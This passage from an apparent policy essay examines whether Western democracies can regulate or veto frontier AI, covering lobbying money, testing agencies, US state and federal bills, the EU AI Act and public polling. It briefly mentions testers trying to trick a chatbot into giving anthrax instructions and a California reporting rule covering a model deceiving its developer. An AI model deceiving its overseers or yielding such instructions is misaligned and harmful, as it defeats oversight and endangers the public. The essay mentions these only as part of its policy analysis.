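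The best-known evidence for the power of money in American politics is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. Changes that only one in five affluent Americans supported happened about 18% of the time, compared with about 45% for changes that four in five supported. The views of middle-income Americans made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted.

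Critics of Gilens and Page pointed out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the data in 2017 and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions, or about one in ten. The rich got their way on 53% of those, or roughly 98 to 87. That is an advantage, but it is far from rule by the rich. Gilens and Page had acknowledged that ordinary people often get what they want, but argued that this was a coincidence that depended on the affluent wanting the same things.

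Their study is weak evidence about AI, however this dispute is resolved. The affluent Americans it examined had incomes at the 90th percentile, so they were people such as lawyers and programmers, many of whom now have reason to fear AI. Its finding that organised interest groups had independent influence is more relevant, because AI companies have begun to act like interest groups.

Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. By February 2026, Meta had set aside about $65 million for state elections, and Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs AI safety rules. Most of the campaign was still to come, but at that point the first two sums together were more than nine times Anthropic's gift. All three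 add up to about 1.3% of the cost of the 2024 elections, which Freedom House puts at $16 billion.

A small share of total election spending can still have a large effect if a group spends it on a few races. In 2024 Fairshake, a group funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and she lost. Such spending could deter other candidates from criticising the industry.

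Money also has less effect when voters are paying attention. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that businesses win mostly on issues the public ignores. Voters now pay attention to AI. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The industry will probably have more success influencing the details of a law, such as what counts as a failed safety test, since few voters will read them.

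European election rules leave less room for this kind of spending. France bans company donations to parties and candidates, and Britain caps what parties may spend on a national campaign, but Germany allows company donations of any size. In Brussels, companies rely on lobbying instead. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying there.

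### Whether legislators can judge the technology

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, its own group of experts on new technology, to study subjects such as missile defence and genetic testing. The office had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Congress cut off its funding in 1995, and the new Republican majority in the House also cut its committees' staff by about a third that year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lost more than a third of its staff during the 1990s.

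Congress has rebuilt some of this. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a team for science and technology assessment. The old office might not have been much help with AI, since its studies often took a year or two and OpenAI now replaces its best model within months. Congress can leave judging each model to an agency, as it did with aircraft and medicines, but it still needs to know enough to write the agency's instructions and to notice when the agency is failing.

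In November more than two dozen members of the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with leaders from both parties. They want it to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, and Lau and colleagues report that it will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. This is a sensible improvisation, but Congress would learn about an accident partly from the industry that caused it.

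European parliaments kept their equivalents of the American office. France's dates from 1983, Britain's from 1989 and Germany's from 1990. All are small, and they summarise research for legislators rather than test AI models, so other bodies have to do the testing, as in the United States.

### Whether governments can carry out decisions

The American testing body, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts part of a loan, for a total of $15 million this year, and reports that the British body has almost six times as much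 money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

IFP, a think tank that wants faster technological progress, estimated what CAISI would need to carry out its tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan. A basic version would cost $26 million a year and a complete one $84 million. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on CAISI as Britain spends on its equivalent, CAISI's budget would be $850 million. The president requested $27 million for 2027, enough for the basic version.

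Few people defend the centre's present budget. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to increase it. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, said the centre would benefit from more resources, and that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. But when a House committee considered a bill on the centre in June, a procedural rule capped the increase at $20 million.

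Besides its funding problems, the centre has no permanent director. The White House fired the new director in April, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials that month about reports of the order. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

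Critics worry that political appointees will soften or suppress the centre's findings. A reasonable defence of the move is that the centre had little influence where it was. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown in June, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. The decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. Officials in the White House may at least be heard. But if they do not publish what they find, Congress and voters will have to trust the president's account of it.

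Britain's AI Security Institute is in much better shape. It lists more than 100 technical staff, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and reports that other governments are treating the institute as a model. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their latest models this summer, they listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, though the centre may have reported some privately. But the institute can't order a company to do anything, and it sees new models early because developers let it.

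The European Union has strong legal powers over AI developers but few staff to enforce them. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from the developers of the largest models, fine them, and in serious cases have a model withdrawn from the European market. It had about 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them worked on frontier models. France and Germany depend on the office because EU law makes the Commission, rather than national regulators, responsible for enforcing the rules on these models. France set up a national institute for AI evaluation in 2025, but mainly to coordinate existing bodies.

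CAISSI's budget makes the American government look weaker than it is. The National Security Agency runs the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, and the Commerce Department needed only a letter to take Fable 5 off the market. The government looks weaker at slower, more routine enforcement. More than 300,000 of about 2.4 million federal workers left in 2025. Lau and colleagues also describe an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia that Commerce agents suspected of smuggling. The agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It restricted Megaspeed's access to American technology on 23 November, after weeks of press coverage. If the department has trouble tracking chips abroad, it would also have trouble enforcing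 a law that depends on knowing who has them.

### Whether too many bodies can block a decision

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama popularised the word "vetocracy" in *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) for a system in which so many people and institutions can block decisions that the government can no longer act for the common good. The United States was his main example. His theory predicts too many vetoes, so it seems a poor reason to think that a democracy could not veto AI.

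Most vetoes in Western states apply to government action, so they preserve the status quo, which currently lets companies train models without permission. Data centres do need permits, and local officials, courts and neighbours can each try to stop one. A system with many vetoes can therefore block a harmless data centre and still allow a dangerous training run.

The new Congress will still have plenty of ways to block an AI law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats, with 56 seats, will need at least four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Some obstacles are within the Democratic Party. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their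 jurisdictions.

Britain has far fewer veto players. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law, and the House of Lords can usually delay it by only about a year. If such a government doesn't create a power to veto AI, the most likely reason is that it doesn't want one. German governments are normally coalitions, and some of their laws need the consent of the chamber that represents the states. No party has had a majority in France's National Assembly since 2022. Germany and France would probably act through the EU anyway, where a law needs approval from the European Parliament and from governments representing 65% of the population. The EU's AI Act became law more than three years after it was proposed.

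### Which parts of democratic capacity are weak

The evidence that democratic institutions are weak is strongest for the United States, and it concerns Congress and the agencies more than the voters. Congress is slow to decide and has not been able to ensure that presidents carry out its decisions. The government has ways to learn about new models but underfunds them, and since June it has withheld more of its findings from the public. It can stop a model in an emergency, but it has not shown that it could enforce an AI law consistently for years against companies with good lawyers.

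Britain is good at finding out the facts about AI and could decide quickly, but its AI Security Institute has no legal enforcement powers. France and Germany have sound elections and fairly stable democracy ratings. Their weak points are at the EU level, where lawmaking is slow and the AI Office has strong powers but few staff to use them.

The case that Western democratic institutions are weak is least convincing when it comes to forming a public will. People in all four countries distrust their governments, and companies can influence the details of laws, but American voters have just taken both chambers of Congress away from the president's party in an election where AI mattered to many of them. This does not show that Western democracies in general are fit to use a veto. Most of the leading Western AI developers are American, so weaknesses in American institutions matter more than those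 in British, French or German ones.

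## What legislatures have done about frontier AI

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that could have kept a dangerous frontier model off the market. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model with an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a company that broke these rules, which would have given judges a veto.

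Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Better algorithms do steadily reduce the computation that a given ability requires, but that is a reason to cover more models. A year later, Newsom signed a weaker law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

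To override the governor's veto of SB 1047, the legislature would have needed two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed with 30 votes in the Senate but fewer than 50 in the Assembly. California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years, and it did not try this time.

### State laws that require disclosure

The weaker law was the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, also written by Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047. It requires developers to publish information about each new frontier model and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law protects employees who report dangers.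 The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a plan.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and closely follows California's law. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois now has a frontier safety law as well, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

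Neither the California law nor the New York law lets the state stop a model. Both legislatures agreed on rules and passed them within a year, but in each state an elected governor removed the strictest rules, which could have kept a model off the market.

The disclosure rules help a state learn the facts, but they have gaps. California's list of reportable incidents includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to report a similar attack.

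### Washington's attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a huge tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. Two pages of the bill set out a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

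On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Senate was less united than that margin suggests, because many of the 99 opposed this moratorium but not preemption in general. Republican leaders had been trying to save a shorter version, and when that deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it. The vote left the states free to regulate AI, and Congress has not taken that freedom away since.

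President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treats some state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with federal rules. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws. He has a strong case about the order, because a president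 cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress.

Pressure can weaken a law without a court ruling, however. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a much lighter replacement. Polis had doubted the original law from the start, so the lawsuits were probably not his only reason.

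The administration also intervened in Republican-controlled Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill to require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate in a letter that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

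### The Great American AI Act

The most developed bipartisan effort in Congress began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft combined safety rules for the largest developers with research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and job training. It would also have preempted, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that safety groups, civil society organisations and unions criticised the preemption clause. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it.

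Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the House committee responsible for its subject. A single bill covering all those subjects would have gone to as many as eight committees. If each committee independently had an 80% chance of approving its part, the chance that all eight would approve would be about 17% (0.8⁸). The real odds are somewhat better, because the Speaker can set committees a deadline and move a bill forward without them.

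The Science Committee took up most of these bills on 25 June. It voted unanimously to give the federal AI testing centre a permanent basis in law, but put off deciding its budget. Obernolte withdrew his amendment to raise the budget, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, also reports that Luz Rivas, a Democrat, dropped an amendment on how data centres affect nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she offered it.

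The bills that advanced required the least of developers. Three would have government scientists draw up voluntary guidelines or programmes, for example on documenting models and tracking their flaws. Others would fund research or training. The committee could agree on these bills because they did not settle any of the disputes about who controls AI development.

None of these bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. At a conference that day, Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" and said the pieces might be recombined into one bill for a vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that he had yet to see a serious AI bill come to the floor. He and 106 other Democrats had just asked the Speaker to cancel a recess so that the House could vote on AI safeguards.

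Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its preemption clause would stop states from adding their own duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats won the midterms, Trahan published an outline that would change this to "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal law. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

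The industry's main reason to accept a federal law is that it would replace state laws, but a federal floor would leave the stricter ones in place. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants a national standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. Trahan may lose the Republicans she needs in the Senate if the law doesn't preempt state laws, but if it does, she may lose Democrats who trust their own states more than Congress.

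Congress can move faster than this. In September 2026 a group of senators introduced a bill to speed up federal permits for projects such as data centres and power plants. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 20 November, and the House had begun debating it by 1 December, according to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026). The bill's four authors were the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of the energy and environment committees, so they controlled the places where it might have stalled. They could also build on several years of negotiation over permits, whereas AI safety has no such history.

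### The dispute over a new committee

Some senators want to fix the problem of overlapping committees by creating a select committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, called for a bipartisan one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, proposed the idea to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Hickenlooper (2026) wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and that a select committee could help it keep pace. Senate Democrats had formed a working group on AI in 2023, which recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years, but Hickenlooper thought too little had come of it.

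Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. Senators whose committees would lose jurisdiction were less supportive. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health and labour, did not endorse the idea. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not taken a position on the proposed committee.

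Two earlier committees suggest that an AI committee's powers would matter more than its existence. In 2007 the House set up a select committee on global warming, but John Dingell, the chairman of Energy and Commerce, objected, and the House gave it no authority to write bills. It held hearings for four years while Energy and Commerce wrote the climate bill, which later died in the Senate. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, could write legislation for both chambers, and it dominated nuclear policy for three decades. It could also block bills, and critics complained that it had grown too close to the industry it oversaw. An AI committee with that much power would replace eight possible obstacles with one, and AI companies could focus their lobbying on it.

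### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and will take over on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress convenes. Bills that have not become law by then expire, so Obernolte and Trahan's 11 bills and the FRONTIER Act would have to start again. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text on the first day, but last summer's committee votes will no longer count.

The new majority says it wants to act. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, said in September that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, names AI as one of her three legislative priorities, but she told FedScoop that politics might make it harder to legislate on than fusion or quantum computing (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts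 ‘more difficult’*). Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in the House. Some Republicans are also open to a deal, including Cruz, who said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

People who work on these bills disagree about how likely Congress is to act. Purser, the advocate of mandatory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". At a conference on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers, the industry's representative, expected some movement but doubted it would go very far (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

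State governments may act sooner. The Democrats took six governorships in November, bringing their total to 30, and won full control of six more states. Governors stopped or weakened the strictest state bills of 2024 and 2025, so a change of governor could matter more than a change in the legislature. But the new governors will face the same threat of lawsuits and lost federal money as their predecessors.

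### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for high-risk areas such as hiring, policing and credit, but it had no special rules for general-purpose models such as those behind today's chatbots. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while legislators were still working on the text. In 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead, partly because French and German companies were building such models. Parliament and the member states agreed in December 2023 on binding rules, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

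The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Since then it has been able to request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. Ignoring a request can bring a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore has a veto rule that an elected legislature approved, which the American states gave up. The rule applies only to the European market, so a developer could still train the model and sell it elsewhere.

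The slow process helped in one way, because if the EU had finished the law in 2022, it would probably have had no rules for frontier models, and legislators would have had to reopen the text to add them.

European legislators have also shown that they can work quickly when they want to loosen a rule. After companies complained that the technical standards for high-risk AI systems were not ready, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the duties for those systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. The change became law about eight months later, just before the deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay shows that opponents of an AI law can keep fighting it after it passes, though it does not affect the Commission's power over general-purpose models.

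### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won a large majority, and the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, said ministers would seek to establish the appropriate legislation. The government has still not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the legislation partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

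The government held back because it feared driving away investment and annoying a much more powerful ally. Changing Parliament's procedures would not remove either fear.

Rost notes that the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026. Its members can question ministers and draw attention to a subject, but they are not elected, and their debates do not bind the government.

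### The speed of AI and the speed of law

Fiefia objected to the three-year preemption clause in the federal proposals because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A model's time horizon, a measure used by the nonprofit evaluator METR, illustrates his point. It is the length of the longest tasks the model completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years and grows by a factor of 2⁹ = 512. A time horizon of 16 hours would then become about 8,200 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

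The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody knows precisely. METR found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, which would give a factor of about 35 over three years. Its data since 2024 suggested 89 days, which would give a factor of about 5,000. Four months is close to several more recent estimates. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models reached in the spring of 2026. The tasks are mostly in software, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of work, and growth could slow within the three years. Even at a factor of 35, legislators in 2027 would be writing rules for systems that nobody has seen.

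State laws also go out of date, so this does not settle whether preemption is a mistake. But the clause would leave only Congress able to respond to a new danger, when otherwise any of the 50 state legislatures could. The clause would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it, and Congress sometimes lets laws lapse through deadlock. In June 2026, Lau and colleagues report, it failed to agree on renewing Section 702, a major surveillance law, although the agencies can continue under existing approvals until March 2027.

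Legislatures are also much faster in an emergency, as the table shows.

| Law | Starting point | Time until it became law |
|---|---|---|
| German bank rescue, 2008 | Cabinet approves the bill | 4 days |
| British Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Government introduces the bill | 6 days |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Treasury asks Congress for the money | 13 days |
| US Patriot Act, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | 45 days |
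| EU delay of high-risk AI duties, 2026 | Commission proposes it | About 8 months |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Commission proposes it | 39 months |

The US House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue bill on 29 September 2008. Share prices fell by about 7% that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later. A visible disaster can make these parliaments act within days, so their rules don't force them to legislate slowly on AI.

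Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan for AI if the first one may be irreversible. Liccardo complains that Congress is waiting for documented harm from AI before acting, as it did with social media. A smaller accident may not prompt a law either. Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, Congress has not passed one in response. Emergency laws also tend to give officials broad powers with little scrutiny. Few members of Congress had time to read the Patriot Act before they voted on it.

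The government in power supported all four emergency laws and wrote much of the text. Congress would have to override Trump's veto to pass an emergency AI law before January 2029, unless an accident changed his mind about regulation.

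## What the public wants, in polls, assemblies and votes on data centres

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but a legislature can't infer from this whether they want a veto. Someone can want slower progress but distrust the officials who would enforce it, or oppose a nearby data centre but use a chatbot every day. Polls record such opinions quickly and cheaply. Citizens' assemblies show what people think after studying a question, and this year's local votes on data centres show how some residents vote when they have the power to refuse one.

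### Polls on the speed of AI

AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development between 24 and 28 September 2026. 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans, 54%, chose "too fast".

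OpenAI's latest pause was in the news that week, which might have raised the figure, but earlier polls suggest that it didn't raise it much. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports that six in ten voters told Fox News early in the year that the use of AI was moving too quickly. An Economist/YouGov poll put the share at 71% in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and YouGov (2026) put it at 65% around the start of June. YouGov's figure fell six points in a few weeks for no obvious reason, so small differences between polls deserve little weight.

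Many people who think AI is advancing too quickly also use it. *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a Pew poll in which 49% of Americans used chatbots at least occasionally and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults must be in both groups. If chatbot use were unrelated to opinion, the overlap would be about 31%.

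"Too fast" also covers several different fears. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver told AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. The veto Amodei proposes would not cover job losses.

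### How the question changes the answer

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and 64% said either that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. AP-NORC's figure is also 64%, but the match is a coincidence, and the institute's question is much closer to an approval rule. The institute's figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI on conditions with people who would never accept it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its wording favoured that position. Few people will say they want a company to build something nobody has shown to be safe, and the question did not mention what they might lose by waiting.

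Pew Research Center (2026) asks a more neutral question and gets a milder answer. It asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, and more than a third say they are equally concerned and excited. The share who are mainly concerned rose only from 50% to 52% between June 2025 and June 2026, although AI models improved greatly during that year.

Two British polls have asked about specific powers. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, commissioned one from YouGov. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies, ran the other.

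| Question | Sample and date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about more AI in daily life | 3,488 Americans, June 2026 | 52% more concerned, 37% equally concerned and excited, 9% more excited |
| A law making developers prove that systems are safe before release | 2,344 Britons, January 2025 | 87% in favour |
| A ban on developing smarter-than-human AI | The same 2,344 Britons | 60% in favour |
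| A power for government or regulators to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm | 3,513 Britons, late 2024 | 88% call it important |

The answers to the last question are the most direct evidence that the public wants a veto, though they concern withdrawing a product rather than stopping a training run. Among the same respondents, support for the ban was 27 points lower than support for a safety test, but a politician who promised either could claim majority support.

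Other Europeans seem less worried than Americans. In a 2024 EU survey, more than 60% of respondents had a positive view of robots and AI at work, although 84% thought AI needed careful management. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%.

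Polls don't support many politicians' assumption that Americans will give up on safety when competition with China comes up. Slightly under half of the AP-NORC sample thought competing with China was highly important, far fewer than said the same about human control. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, 79% thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development.

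In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a hawk could also choose it. None of these questions was about whether the United States should stop if China carried on, which is the choice a president would probably face.

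People who want restrictions also doubt that the government can manage them. Bevan reports that 63% of the voters in the Fox News poll lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. He also cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% thought there was too little regulation of AI and 21% thought there was too much. A voter can hold both views, and could then support an AI agency in a poll but object to paying for it.

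### How much AI matters to voters

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in a midterm exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That is a high figure for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections, but it doesn't show how AI ranks against other issues, because a voter could call prices, health care, immigration and AI all major factors. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% could include voters who were concerned only about the effect of data centres on their electricity bills.

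Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in 2025 hardly anyone named AI or technology. Concern has grown since then, but a question that suggests AI as an answer will produce a higher number than one that doesn't.

Voters who care most about AI may not know which party to choose. Labow reports that 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. The Democrats won Congress without persuading most people that they would handle AI well, so their mandate on the subject is weaker than one might infer from the 56%.

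### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly usually works like this:

1. The organisers send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses.
2. From those who accept, a second lottery picks a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education.
3. The members hear from experts and from advocates on different sides, and question them.
4. They discuss the subject in small groups, with trained moderators who keep the talkative from dominating.
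5. They draft recommendations, vote on them, and deliver them to whoever commissioned the assembly.

The first step is a weak point because most people decline the invitation. If 4% of 20,000 people accept, the second lottery draws from 800 people who had the time and interest to take part. It can correct for age and education, but not easily for curiosity or trust in public bodies.

Belgium held an assembly on AI in 2024, while it was chairing the meetings of EU governments. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April and produced nine main messages on how the EU should handle AI. Ministers had no duty to adopt them. The timing also limited the assembly's influence, since negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act the previous December. In Britain, the charity Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public in November 2023 to follow the events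 around the government's AI Safety Summit and make recommendations, which were also non-binding.

Groups this small are more useful for drawing out people's reasons than for measuring public opinion. Even a perfectly random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 13 points. If 55% of such a panel wanted to forbid superintelligence, the organisers could not tell whether most Belgians would agree after attending the same three weekends.

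Deliberative polls use larger samples. Meta and researchers at Stanford held one on AI in 2023 with about 1,500 people in four countries, but they asked participants how chatbots should behave rather than whether to build more capable ones. South Korea's experience with nuclear power is a better guide to how deliberation might affect a veto. In 2017 its government suspended work on two reactors and promised to follow the verdict of a citizens' panel.

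| View among the 471 panel members | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Stop for good | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| Undecided or no answer | 35.8% | 0% (final choice between the two) |

Most of the apparent 23-point jump in support for the reactors, which advocates of deliberation often emphasise, came from undecided people making up their minds. Among people who already had an opinion at the start, 57% wanted to resume construction (36.6 ÷ 64.2), and the balance between the two sides moved by less than three points. If AI followed the same pattern, an assembly would mainly show a government how people who are unsure, such as the 37% in Pew's poll, would divide.

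The government resumed construction, as promised. But a promise is the weakest way to bind a government. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron told 150 French citizens that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter", then rejected some and let parliament weaken others. Ireland used a firmer process to decide on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution, parliament agreed to hold a referendum, and about 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. The referendum was binding, but parliament could have declined to call it.

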